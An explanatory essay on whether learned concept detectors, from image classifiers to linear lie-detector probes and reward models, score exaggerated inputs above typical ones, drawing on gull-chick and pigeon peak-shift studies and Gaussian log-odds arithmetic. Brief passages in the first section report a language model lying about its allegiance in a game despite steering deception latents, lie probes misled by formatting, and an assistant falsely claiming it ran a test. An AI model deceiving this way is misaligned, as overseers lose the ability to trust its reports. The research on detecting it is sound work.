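# Do learned concept detectors respond most strongly to caricatures rather than typical instances?

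## What would it mean for a detector to prefer a caricature?

A concept detector is a learned function that takes an input, or a neural network's activations on that input, and returns a score for how strongly some concept is present. Activations are the values that the network's units take while processing an input such as a picture or a passage of text. The score is the detector's raw output, before anyone converts it to a probability or compares it with a cut-off. Engineers use concept detectors to label photographs, check language models' activations for signs of lying, and grade those models' answers.

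A detector "prefers" caricatures if it gives them higher scores than ordinary examples. A dog detector can separate dogs from everything else well whether its highest score goes to an ordinary Labrador, a drawing of a dog with an enormous muzzle, or a patch of coloured static. The difference matters when people read the score as a measure of how doglike something is, or train another system to raise it.

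### What the detectors learn from

The most familiar detector is the output of an image classifier. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained one on 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. For each picture, it computes one score per class, and training pushes the correct class's score above the rest. The network has separate outputs for individual dog breeds but none for "dog".

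A linear probe can get at the broader concept. It is a simple classifier that reads the activations of a network someone has already trained. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, built probes for 148 concepts, dog among them, on an image classifier called ResNet50. For each concept they took 50 pictures that contained it and 50 that did not, recorded the activations *z* at a late layer, and fitted a weight vector *v* and a constant *b* so that the score

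*s* = *v* · *z* + *b*

came out positive for the pictures with a dog and negative for those without. The negative examples are the contrast set, the things a detector learns to tell the concept apart from.

The same recipe works for lying. The linear probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026) compute a score of this form from a language model's activations on a transcript, with falsehoods as the positive examples. But researchers disagree about what the contrast should be. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight earlier linear probes that differed mainly in their training data. Some learned from true and false statements about simple facts. Others learned from true statements only, with an instruction to be honest before some copies and an instruction to be dishonest before others. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses the second design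 and leaves out the last five tokens (word fragments) of each statement, so the probe has to rely on the model's reaction to the instruction and not on whether the fact is true.

These choices change what the score measures. Von Klinski and colleagues tested probes on questions where the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. On the language model Llama 3.3 70B, nearly all the earlier probes did worse than chance, usually rating the wrong answer as more truthful. The one exception had ranked answers the wrong way round on other tests. When the researchers added training questions whose instructions demanded a wrong answer, their new probe separated true from false answers perfectly on this test. An input that one of the older probes scores as most dishonest might therefore flagrantly break an instruction without being a lie.

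A sparse autoencoder involves no chosen contrast set. It is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite activations as a combination of a few active components from a large dictionary. Each component is called a latent, and its score is how active it is on a given input. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) used a small language model's activations on 1,000 truthful and 1,000 deceptive statements as training data. After training, a person or an automatic procedure names a latent, for example "dog" or "deception", based on what it responds to, and the name can be wrong. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), turning latents with automatic deception-related labels all the way up or down did not stop a model from lying about its allegiance in a game. This suggests either that the labels were inaccurate or that the latents did not capture the mechanism behind the lies.

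A reward model scores how good a response is. In the common design that *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes, a prompt and a response pass through a language model together, and a linear layer turns the activations at the final token into one number. The training data are pairs: people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

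P(A over B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)),

where *r* is the score and σ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) applies the same scheme to pictures, so a prompt asking for a dog would yield two generated images and a human choice between them. The concept is "a good response to this prompt". Dogginess or honesty comes into it only as far as people's choices favoured it.

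### Why the score and not the probability

A classifier turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

*P*(class *c*) = exp(*S*(*c*)) / Σ exp(*S*(*k*)), summed over all classes *k*.

The result of this step depends only on the differences between scores. In a classifier with two classes, dog and wolf, a picture with a dog score of 10 and a wolf score of 3.1 gets a dog probability of 0.999. A picture with scores of 30 and 23.1 gets the same probability, though its dog score is 20 points higher. A probe with a single output has a related problem, because the sigmoid flattens at high scores. A score of 7 becomes 0.9991 and a score of 14 becomes 0.9999992, so doubling the score raises the probability by less than 0.001.

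The probability can even fall while the evidence for a concept grows. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues count 117 dog breeds among ResNet50's 1,000 classes. If a picture raised all 117 breed scores equally, far above the scores of the other classes, each breed would get a probability below 1 percent.

Simonyan and colleagues searched for the image that would most excite a class output. They maximized the class's score rather than its probability, because a search for high probability can succeed just by lowering the scores of the other classes. They also tried maximizing probability, and the resulting images were less visually distinct. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports the same result but offers another possible cause, that it is harder to optimize through softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities.

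So "responds most strongly" has to mean "gives the highest score". The scale of the scores is arbitrary, and a 12 from one detector can't be compared with a 12 from another. In *Probing the Probes*, the training pictures for all 148 concepts were perfectly separable, and when that happens, a fitting procedure with no limit on the weights can keep increasing them, and the scores with them, forever. For reward models, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that training supervises only the differences between responses to the same prompt. A reward model that added 50 points to every response to one prompt would fit the data equally well, so its scores can be used to rank answers to the same question but not to compare answers to different questions.

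### Typical instances, best examples, caricatures and degenerate maxima

A typical instance of a concept is a member near the centre of how its members vary. Researchers often ask people to judge which members are typical. According to Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, the most common method is to give participants a category name and about 30 seconds to write down members, then count how many participants list each one. Another is to ask participants to rate members on a scale from very typical to very atypical. A Labrador is a reasonable choice for a typical dog, since American undergraduates consider it a better member of the category than a poodle.

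That last example comes from *Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000), whose experiment shows why the best example of a category is not always its central member. In the study, 24 tree professionals and 20 students rated how good an example of "tree" each of 48 species was. Similarity to other trees did not determine either group's ratings. The students favoured species they knew. The professionals favoured tall species and marked down weedy ones, so their best examples were of extreme rather than average height. The paper also cites an earlier finding that the best example of "clothes to wear in the snow" is a down jacket, which is the warmest garment rather than the one most like the others. A detector that gave its highest scores to the tallest trees would depart from the average tree in the same way as the professionals' ratings.

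A caricature is an input that people still recognize as the concept but that exaggerates the features setting it apart from the contrast set. Face researchers have made this precise. Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, started from laser scans of 140 heads, described each face by how it deviated from the average face, and multiplied the deviation by a constant:

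face(*k*) = average + *k* × (individual − average).

At *k* = 1 the result is the true face, at 0.25 a nearly average one, and at 1.25 a caricature. A face-recognition network identified people more accurately as *k* rose because images of different people became less similar by the network's measure. The similarity between images of the same person barely changed. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the network responds more strongly to caricatures.

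What counts as exaggeration depends on the comparison. A caricature of a dog would have a longer muzzle if dogs are compared with cats, but a shorter one if they are compared with wolves. Exaggeration also has no natural stopping point. In *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex*, Elson, Schluppeck and Johnston (2023) had nine volunteers push faces away from the average until they stopped looking natural, then generated "hyper-caricatures" well past that point. An image can be physically impossible and still be recognizable as a face, so a caricature need not look natural.

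A caricature differs from a degenerate maximum, an input that scores very high but that people do not recognize as the concept at all. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced the classic examples in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* by repeatedly altering images at random and keeping those that a classifier labelled most confidently. Altering individual pixels produced images that looked like television static, yet for 45 of 1,000 classes the classifier assigned them a probability of at least 99 percent. A second method, which favoured regular patterns, did better, reaching a median confidence across classes of 88 percent after 5,000 rounds, similar to that for natural photographs.

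Dogs and cats were nevertheless among the harder classes to fool. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the classifier had seen more pictures of them, or that softmax made high confidence harder to reach. To be classified confidently as a Japanese spaniel, for example, an image has to score high for that breed and low for the closely related Blenheim spaniel. Because they measured only confidence, we know that a nonsense image can be classified as confidently as a photograph, but not whether it scores higher than the highest-scoring photograph of a real dog.

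For lying, a typical instance might be an assistant saying it ran a test when it didn't. A caricature might be a stage villain gleefully giving a speech in which every sentence is false. A degenerate maximum might be a string of unrelated word fragments.

### Three questions that evidence can answer

To test whether a dog detector gives its highest scores to typical dogs or extreme ones, a researcher needs a large set of real dog pictures, the detector's score for each, and a measure of typicality that does not come from the detector. The measure must be independent because the top-scoring dogs are extreme on the detector's own scale by definition. Scores that keep rising as dogs get further from the average, in the direction away from the contrast set, would support the caricature view. Scores that peak near the average and fall off on all sides would count against it. *From Pixels to Human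 Typicality Judgments* (Inbar and Golan, 2025) gives some reason to expect rising scores. It compares three models of category structure, and the one closest to a classifier's output ranks extreme members above central ones. For some detectors, the test may show little. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) describes latents that work almost like switches, high under one kind of instruction and suppressed under the other, which leaves less room to rank one deceptive case above another.

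A detector prefers a caricature, in one sense, if some artificial input scores higher than every real one. Researchers in animal behaviour call the equivalent for animals a supernormal stimulus: an artificial object that draws a stronger response than any natural one. A single synthetic picture that outscores every photograph in a large collection is good evidence that a detector has this preference, and a larger collection makes the evidence stronger. It is harder to show that a detector lacks the preference, because a search may fail only because the method is weak. Evidence against the preference therefore requires repeated failures by a method known to work on other detectors.

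If an artificial input gets the strongest response, we can test whether it is a caricature or a degenerate maximum by asking people who do not know which detector it came from what it depicts. It is a caricature if they answer "a dog" and can say what is exaggerated about it, and a degenerate maximum if they see static. Giving them the label first would spoil the test. Nguyen and colleagues note that many of their images start to make sense once the viewer knows the label, such as the "baseball" that consists of red stitching on a white background.

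The search method also affects the answer. *Feature Visualization* reports that unconstrained optimization produces images full of noise. To suppress such noise, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues randomly rotated, scaled and cropped the image during the search, and they got exaggerated features closely related to the concept. A caricature found this way is the highest-scoring input that the constraints allowed, but the excluded noise could still score higher.

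The three answers can differ. A detector could rank ordinary Labradors above every odd-looking dog in a photograph collection and still give its highest score to an image of static.

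## Why do animals and people respond more to exaggerated signals?

Decades before engineers trained networks on photographs, biologists were asking which input draws the strongest response. An observer can score an animal's response by counting a behaviour, such as the number of times a chick pecks at a beak.

In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen argued that innate behaviour never responds to a whole situation, only to a few parts of it, which he called sign stimuli. For example, an English robin holding a territory attacks a bundle of red breast feathers but ignores a complete stuffed young robin, whose breast is brown. If an animal responds to so few features, an artificial object might be able to provide more of them than any real one does.

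### The gull chick and the striped rod

Herring gulls have a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip. A newly hatched chick pecks at the spot, and the parent regurgitates food. In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck reported how chicks responded to a series of model heads, each slightly altered. Ross-Smith (2009) describes the results in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. A long, narrow bill drew extra pecking, but the most effective object was a slender red rod, pointed at one end, with three white bands close to the point, even though it looked quite unlike a gull's head.

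Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test this result statistically. Ross-Smith did, using a related species, the lesser black-backed gull, on an island in the Bristol Channel. She hatched the chicks in an incubator so they had never seen a parent. In 30 seconds, 31 chicks pecked an average of 21.7 times at the rod and 17.1 times at a model of an adult's head. This is a clear difference of about 27 percent, but the model was a flat piece of card, not a live parent.

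Ross-Smith then gave the model head one feature of the rod at a time and tested the modified heads on 22 chicks. The plain head drew 10.4 pecks per 30 seconds. White stripes raised that to 17.1 and a red bill to 13.9, while a longer or thinner bill made almost no difference. The rod, which has all four features, drew 20.9. The four gains add up to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's gain of 10.5. So the chicks responded roughly as if they were adding up features, which is also how a linear probe computes its score.

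The features' effects no longer added up when Ross-Smith instead tested models with three of the four features. In that test the plain head drew 20.1 pecks, nearly twice as many as before, and the rod drew 22.0, which was not significantly more. She suggests that seeing so many attractive objects had made the chicks peck more in general, and that a few of the rod's features were enough to bring their pecking near its maximum.

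It's unclear what the rod exaggerates. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching in the nest first sees the bill from below, where the red spot looks long and thin. Ross-Smith made a card model of that view, and it did no better than the ordinary profile. The rod's most effective feature was its white stripes, which no gull has on its bill.

Ross-Smith found some support for another explanation, that the rod resembles food. Parents feed young chicks soft prey such as ragworms, which are reddish and segmented. She also cites a 1981 study by Conover and Miller in which chicks called to head-like models but stayed fairly quiet in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* likewise suggests that tern chicks are specially adapted to respond to fish-like objects attached to the beak. If the food explanation is right,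 pecking measures responses to both "parent" and "food", and the rod may be a caricature of a worm. Ross-Smith could not rule out that the rod merely happens to excite the chick's nervous system.

Evidence on real bills is more modest. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* reports that chicks pecked more at a dummy head with a larger red spot, within the natural range of sizes. In Ross-Smith's own test, chicks responded less to small spots but equally well to medium and large ones. That looks more like a response to any spot above a minimum size than a preference for the biggest.

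Another of Tinbergen's gull experiments needed correcting. He had shown chicks model heads with yellow bills and patches of various colours, and later writers often cited the result as a preference for red. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) points out that the original data showed more pecks at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen had presented the red-patched model more often than the others, which he later decided was an error of method, so he adjusted his figures.

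The Dutch team built replicas and ran the experiment both ways. When they showed the red patch more often than the other models, it again failed to get the strongest response, because the chicks lost interest in it more than in the others. Tinbergen said he had shown all the models equally often, but he never did. When the team did so, the chicks responded most to red and the other models kept their order, which supported his adjusted conclusion. Carel ten Cate also wrote an essay on how Tinbergen's accounts departed further from the data over the years. His former doctoral student Machteld (2013) reproduces its abstract.

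The correction concerns the colour of the patch and does not affect the rod result. But it does complicate treating behaviour as a score, because a chick's response to an object depends on how often it has already seen that object, whereas a trained network with fixed weights gives the same input the same score every time.

### Bigger and brighter eggs

Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, studied how herring gulls recognize their eggs with Rudolf Drent. The research spanned twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, according to *L’univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, Baerends made about two hundred fake eggs, including giant and square ones, and replaced real eggs in a colony on the island of Terschelling with them. The gulls ignored a flat egg beside the nest and had little interest in square ones. They tried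 hardest to retrieve big objects with rounded corners.

Ghirlanda and Enquist report in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* that Baerends and Drent also placed pairs of grey dummies on the nest rim. The gulls consistently chose the lighter one, except that they did not reliably prefer pure white to darker shades. The claim in the university's popular account that colour did not interest the birds therefore seems too strong.

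An older experiment on ringed plovers comes closer to caricature. Plovers lay light brown eggs with dark brown speckles on brownish-grey sand or gravel. In 1937 Koehler and Zagarus offered them white dummy eggs with black speckles, and the birds preferred these to normal eggs. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that the birds preferred the dummies because they exaggerate how a normal egg differs from the ground, making its light parts lighter and its dark parts darker. They call this interpretation provisional because the experimenters tested no other dummies. One test would be to offer a dark egg with light speckles, which contrasts with the ground in the opposite way. Their model predicts that plovers would choose a normal egg more often than a plain egg coloured like the ground, and the plain egg more often than the dark one.

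### Peak shift

Researchers have to guess which contrast set shaped animals' responses to eggs and beaks, but in the laboratory they can choose it. In a classic 1959 study, Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a yellowish-green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres (nm), but not for pecking at a light of another wavelength. When he tested them on a range of colours, their strongest response had shifted from 550 nm, away from the unrewarded colour. The shift was larger when the two training colours were closer together. Psychologists call this peak shift. Pigeons trained on the rewarded colour alone did not show it.

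Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation in 1937. Rewarding pecks at one wavelength creates a tendency to peck that is strongest at that wavelength and fades on either side, forming a bell-shaped excitatory curve. Withholding reward at another wavelength creates a tendency not to peck, forming an inhibitory curve that peaks at that second wavelength. The response to any colour is the height of the excitatory curve minus the height of the inhibitory one.

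Suppose that excitation reaches 100 units at 550 nm and inhibition reaches 60 units at 560 nm, and that both curves are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 15 nm. The subtraction then gives these values:

| Wavelength (nm) | Excitation | Inhibition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 41 | 8 | 33 |
| 540 | 80 | 25 | 55 |
| 544 | 92 | 34 | 58 |
| 550 | 100 | 48 | 52 |
| 560 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 570 | 41 | 48 | −7 |

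Excitation is highest at 550 nm, but inhibition from the neighbouring unrewarded colour cancels almost half of it. At 544 nm, excitation is 8 units lower and inhibition is 14 units lower, so the response is stronger. Below 544 nm, excitation falls faster than inhibition, and the response weakens again. The pigeon therefore responds most to a colour it never saw in training. If the unrewarded light is at 590 nm instead, inhibition at 550 nm is less than 2 units and the peak moves by less than 1 nm. With no unrewarded colour, there is no inhibition and the peak stays at 550 nm.

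The same arithmetic puts the weakest response beyond the unrewarded colour, at about 577 nm in this example. This is hard to observe because pecking can't fall below zero. In 1965 Guttman avoided this problem by first rewarding pecks at 19 colours from 510 to 600 nm, which raised responding across that range. He then rewarded only one of two neighbouring colours. Averaged over six birds, responding was weakest beyond the unrewarded colour.

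Ghirlanda and Enquist point out that Spence had to assume bell-shaped curves, which cannot add up to a response that keeps rising, as animals' responses to louder sounds often do. They also note that simply adding the curves gave wrong predictions after training with two or three rewarded colours.

### How general the effect is

Peak shift occurs in animals other than pigeons. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed how animals respond to new stimuli that resemble familiar ones. They found similar patterns in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including humans. The patterns were also similar for light and sound, and for learned and inherited responses. Ghirlanda and Enquist also found no difference in principle between peak shift and responses to supernormal stimuli.

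Zebra finches can learn to prefer exaggerated signals without training in a conditioning chamber. A young male learns what females look like from his mother, with his father as the contrast. He later prefers females whose beak colour differs from his father's even more than his mother's does.

The size of the effect depends on how the stimulus changes. The review separates changes that add stimulation, such as a louder noise, from changes that rearrange a constant amount of it, such as a different colour of equal brightness. The response often keeps rising as stimulation is added, and some new stimuli draw a much stronger response than the familiar one. With rearrangement, the response peaks close to the familiar stimulus and is not much stronger there than at the familiar stimulus itself.

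A 1975 experiment by Huff, Sherman and Cohn illustrates the rising pattern. They trained some rats to respond to noise at 87 decibels but not at 78, and trained others to do the opposite. The first group responded more as the noise got louder, and the second responded more as it got quieter. The rats' responses therefore depended on how far the noise was from the unrewarded level, not on loudness itself.

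Ghirlanda and Enquist's geometric model offers a reason for the two patterns. It represents each stimulus as a list of receptor activations and predicts the response from

*d*(*s*) = *s* · *s*⁺ − *s* · *s*⁻,

where *s* is the new stimulus, *s*⁺ the rewarded one and *s*⁻ the unrewarded one. This is the same as *s* · (*s*⁺ − *s*⁻), a linear probe whose weight vector points from the negative example to the positive one. A louder or quieter sound moves along a straight line in the space of activations, so *d* keeps growing in one direction. A change of colour follows a curve, because one receptor quietens as another becomes active, and somewhere along the curve *d* has to turn down.

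Under some conditions the response peaks at the trained value, or even at the average of several trained values. Jenkins and Harrison rewarded pigeons for responding to a 1,000-hertz tone but not to silence. The pigeons responded most at or near 1,000 hertz, because silence differs equally from every tone and so doesn't push the response up or down in pitch. Kalish and Guttman rewarded pigeons for responding to either of two colours. The pigeons had two favourites when the colours were 30 nm apart, but a single favourite midway between them when they were 10 nm apart. A contrast set that lies to one side seems to turn a preference for the middle into a preference for the extreme.

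### Caricatures in human recognition

People can recognize Richard Nixon from a drawing with exaggerated jowls. Scientific American's *Extreme Function*, co-written by the neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran, attributes this to peak shift. A rat that has learned to choose rectangles over squares prefers a longer, thinner rectangle to the one it trained on. The article compares the rat to a person looking at the caricature, which exaggerates what sets Nixon's face apart from the average male face. This is an analogy, and the article doesn't report an experiment on faces.

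Gillian Rhodes, Susan Brennan and Susan Carey ran such an experiment in 1987, with computer-generated line drawings of people the participants knew. Participants identified caricatures faster than accurate drawings. But when they rated how good a likeness each drawing was, they favoured only a slight exaggeration.

Recognizing a caricature faster also doesn't necessarily mean responding more strongly to the person's face. In *Superportraits*, a book on caricature, Rhodes considers several possible explanations for the faster recognition. Exaggeration may enlarge the features that matter, or it may make a face more distinctive, so that fewer other faces compete with it. People may also have stored an exaggerated memory of the face. The face-recognition network that Hill and colleagues tested fits the distinctiveness explanation. Rhodes concludes that caricatures work for many kinds of objects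 besides faces, and for other animals and computer recognition systems as well as humans.

Recordings from single brain cells are closer to a detector's score because a cell's firing rate is a number. In 2006, David Leopold and colleagues recorded from the brains of monkeys looking at human faces and found that many cells fired more as a face moved further from the average. In 2009, Winrich Freiwald, Doris Tsao and Margaret Livingstone used cartoon faces with adjustable features. Many of the cells they measured fired most at one extreme of a feature, such as the largest eyes, and least at the opposite extreme. Both teams used fixed sets of faces, so they could not test whether more extreme faces would have made the cells fire more. More recent work avoids this limit by synthesizing images to activate living neurons.

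Studies of category learning help explain why a memory might be exaggerated. In a 2003 paper, Robert Goldstone and colleagues compared how accurately people classified the average member of a category and a member shifted away from a rival category. People did relatively well on the shifted member when they had learned the two categories in relation to each other, and on the average member when they had learned each category more independently. In 2010, Tyler Davis and Bradley Love found a matching distortion in memory. People who had learned to tell two categories apart remembered a category's members as further from the other category than they really were.

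People can also come to favour extreme examples without contrasting one category with another. Lawrence Barsalou argued in 1985 that people judge some categories by an ideal that serves a goal. For example, the best food to eat on a diet has no calories, however many the average diet food contains. The tree professionals in the study by Lynch and colleagues may also have been judging by an ideal when they favoured tall species, so their preference does not by itself show that they had learned to tell trees from shorter plants.

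### Where exaggeration stops working

The gull chicks preferred red and stripes, but within a limited range of sizes. Ross-Smith offered 54 of them striped rods of seven diameters. Pecking rose from 13.3 pecks per 30 seconds at 1 millimetre to 18.6 at 3 and 4.5 millimetres, then fell to 15.7 at 12 millimetres. When she let chicks choose between two strips with three stripes each, all but the keenest peckers preferred 3-millimetre stripes to 6-millimetre ones.

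The rod is also a poor example of a caricature, because someone who did not know its history would hardly call it a gull's head. For this reason, Scientific American distinguishes peak shift from what it calls the "gull chick principle". In peak shift, one can name what the artist or experimenter has exaggerated. Under the gull chick principle, an object happens to suit the wiring of the visual system without exaggerating any obvious feature. The article suggests that the chick's neurons may follow a rule such as "the more red contours the better". It describes the rod as yellow with red stripes. Those colours are wrong by Ross-Smith's account, but a red rod with white rings would also have plenty of red edges.

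An argument John Staddon made in 1975 applies to both cases. Natural selection can correct an animal's response only to things the animal meets. Suppose a bird must tell its eggs from pebbles that are smaller than any egg. Selection will weaken a strong response to small objects, because birds that sit on pebbles waste their time. But if oversized egg-like objects never appear near a nest, a strong response to them does no harm, and selection won't remove it. A response that increases from pebbles to eggs may therefore keep increasing for objects larger than eggs.

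A lack of selection pressure allows a preference for size but does not create one. Something else has to make the response increase with size, such as the need to reject pebbles. The same lack of pressure also allows preferences unrelated to enlarging a familiar feature. Ross-Smith describes these as hidden preferences, which do not show until the animal meets the right object. Simple neural networks in studies she cites developed them for no adaptive reason. One of her examples in birds is the least auklet, a small seabird. Females prefer males with artificial crests like those of related species, although males of their own species have no crest to exaggerate.

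## Why would training make a detector score extreme cases above typical ones?

Staddon's argument about birds also applies to trained detectors, since training corrects a detector's score only on inputs that occur in training. The task of telling a concept from a contrast set is often the reason extreme cases score higher than typical ones, because an extreme case can be better evidence for the concept.

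### Two classes with the same spread

Suppose a detector has to tell dogs from cats by muzzle length alone, on a scale where cats average 0 and dogs average 2. Both groups follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a variance of 1, and there are equally many of each. The height of the curve at a given length, called the density, shows how common that length is. The best score for telling the groups apart is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the dog density divided by the cat density:

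*s*(*x*) = −(*x* − 2)²/2 + *x*²/2 = 2*x* − 2.

The squared terms cancel and leave a straight line, which has no maximum. A typical dog, at *x* = 2, scores 2. A dog at *x* = 4 scores 6, although the density of dogs there is only 0.135 of its peak. Dogs with such muzzles are rare, but cats with them are far rarer, so the odds in favour of "dog" rise from about 7 to 1 at *x* = 2 to about 400 to 1 at *x* = 4.

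Dogs at *x* = 0 and *x* = 4 are equally unusual, since both lie two units from the average dog. But the dog at *x* = 0 scores −2, because most animals with that muzzle length are cats. The score therefore measures how strongly the evidence favours dogs over cats rather than how typical the dog is.

The result also holds for many features at once. In their lecture notes, Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) show that for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance matrix Σ, the log-odds equal *w* · *x* + *b*, with

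*w* = Σ⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀).

Here *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are the averages of the concept and the contrast set, and Σ records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Logistic regression, a common way to fit a linear probe, produces a score of the same form with weaker assumptions, according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto. A linear probe's score is a linear function of the features whatever the data look like, and this form is correct when the classes are Gaussian with equal spread.

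The training objective doesn't penalize very high scores on positive examples. In logistic regression, the loss on a positive example with score *s* is log(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), which falls from 0.127 at a score of 2 to 0.0025 at a score of 6 and keeps shrinking as the score rises. *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification* (Saleh, Elgammal and Feldman, 2016) makes the related point that once an image classifier gets an image right, as it usually does with typical images, that image has little further effect on the loss. Training concentrates on the boundary between classes and gives no special weight to typical members.

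Saleh and colleagues also stress that objects can be atypical in many ways, most of them unrelated to the boundary. A three-legged dog is atypical, but a muzzle-length detector would score it like any other dog. So the Gaussian result predicts high scores for dogs that are extreme in the direction away from the contrast set, not for atypical dogs in general.

In a sample of 1,000 dogs, the longest muzzle would on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a score of about 8.5. But if dogs vary independently in 100 features, each with a variance of 1, that dog is only slightly farther from the average dog than a typical dog is, at a distance of about 10.5 instead of about 10. The highest-scoring real example can therefore be unremarkable in nearly every respect except the one the detector measures.

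### A wider contrast set

Many contrast sets are more varied than the concept. A detector that has to tell dogs from everything else faces much more variety among the negatives than among the dogs. Suppose the negatives still average 0 but have a standard deviation of 2. The log-odds become

*s*(*x*) = −(*x* − 2)²/2 + *x*²/8 + log 2.

The squared terms no longer cancel, so the score follows a curve. It is 1.19 at the average dog, reaches its maximum of 1.36 at *x* = 2.67, and falls to 0.69 at *x* = 4. Beyond *x* = 4.57 it is negative, because an animal with such a muzzle is more likely to come from the varied contrast set than to be a dog.

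The score is highest past the average dog, in the direction away from the contrast set. This is peak shift again, for much the same reason as in Spence's account, except that the score depends on the ratio of the two curves rather than their difference.

If the contrast set has standard deviation *σ*, the peak is at 2*σ*²/(*σ*² − 1). This table shows how the peak moves:

| Standard deviation of the contrast set | Position of the highest score | Its lead over the score at the average dog |
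|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (rises forever) | unlimited |
| 1.1 | 11.52 | 7.87 |
| 1.5 | 3.60 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.0002 |

As the contrast set spreads out, its density becomes nearly flat across the range where dogs occur. The score then depends almost entirely on the dog density, which is highest at the average dog. The highest-scoring case moves closer to the average dog, and its lead in score shrinks even faster. When the contrast set has a standard deviation of 3, a caricature still scores higher than the average dog, but the difference would be hard to detect in practice.

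In this arithmetic, moving the contrast set's average closer to the dogs makes the shift smaller, whereas in Hanson's pigeons the shift was larger when the two training colours were closer together.

A detector benefits from a wide contrast set only if it can learn a curved score, and a linear probe can't. One standard way to fit a straight line is to give both classes their average variance, 2.5, which yields *s*(*x*) = 0.8*x* − 0.8. At *x* = 6 this line gives a score of 4, higher than for any shorter muzzle. The correct log-odds there are −2.81, or about 17 to 1 against a dog. The preference for extremes here comes from the detector's linear form and contradicts the evidence.

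People use straight lines anyway, often with good results. In lecture slides, Fox (2014) acknowledges that real data are not Gaussian and don't have equal spreads, but suggests that Gaussian methods still perform well because the data can support only simple boundaries. A boundary can work well among the training examples and still give badly wrong scores far from them.

If the contrast set is narrower than the concept, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correct score has a minimum and rises without limit in both directions. A typical dog scores 7.3, while an input at *x* = −6, on the opposite side of the cats from the dogs, scores 39. That input looks nothing like a dog, but it scores higher because it looks even less like the cats in the contrast set. High scores of this kind count as degenerate maxima.

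### Exaggerating a feature that is not part of the concept

So far the detector has had one useful feature. If it has two correlated features, it can give higher scores to inputs that exaggerate something unrelated to the concept.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is associated with blood pressure but not with age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a detector has to use a patient's age to determine whether their pressure is unusually high. Age improves the prediction even though it doesn't predict the disease by itself. Statisticians call this kind of variable a suppressor variable.

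To put numbers on this, measure both features in standard deviations from the healthy average. Healthy people average (0, 0), for blood pressure and age, and sick people average (1, 0). Within each group the two features have a correlation of 0.8, which is higher than in reality but makes the effect easy to see. The formula for the weights gives

*w* = Σ⁻¹(1, 0) = (1, −0.8)/0.36 = (2.78, −2.22).

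With the constant *b* = −1.39, a typical sick person scores 1.39. Someone with the same blood pressure who is two standard deviations younger scores 5.83. The higher score is correct, because a given blood pressure is more worrying in a younger person. But sick people are no younger on average than healthy ones, so a picture of the disease that exaggerated youth would misrepresent it.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the general rule. If the two features have standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and correlation *c*, the suppressor's weight is −*c* · *s*₁/*s*₂ times the weight of the informative feature, so it is zero only when the features are uncorrelated. They also show that several popular methods for explaining a model's decisions would wrongly present the suppressor as important.

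Neuroscientists met this problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings. A classifier can give a large weight to a sensor even when the brain area beneath it is not involved in the task, so the weights can mislead researchers about which areas are involved. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) constructed a two-sensor example in which the best classifier gives twice as much weight to the sensor with no information about the task as to the informative one. Adding the uninformative sensor raises the correlation with the correct answer from 0.83 to 0.92 because it helps cancel noise in the informative sensor.

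Haufe and colleagues distinguish the weight vector *w*, which they call an extraction filter, from the activation pattern. The weight vector is the direction that best separates the classes, while the activation pattern shows how the signal appears in the measurements. In this two-class setting, the pattern points along the difference between the class averages. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data recovers the pattern. In the medical example, this turns (2.78, −2.22) into a multiple of (1, 0), which is blood pressure alone. The two directions coincide when the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, but in this example they are 39 degrees apart.

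The distinction affects which extreme inputs score highest. When a search can change blood pressure and age freely, the score rises fastest along *w*, so the search makes the patient both more hypertensive and younger. It soon reaches combinations of blood pressure and age that hardly any real patient has.

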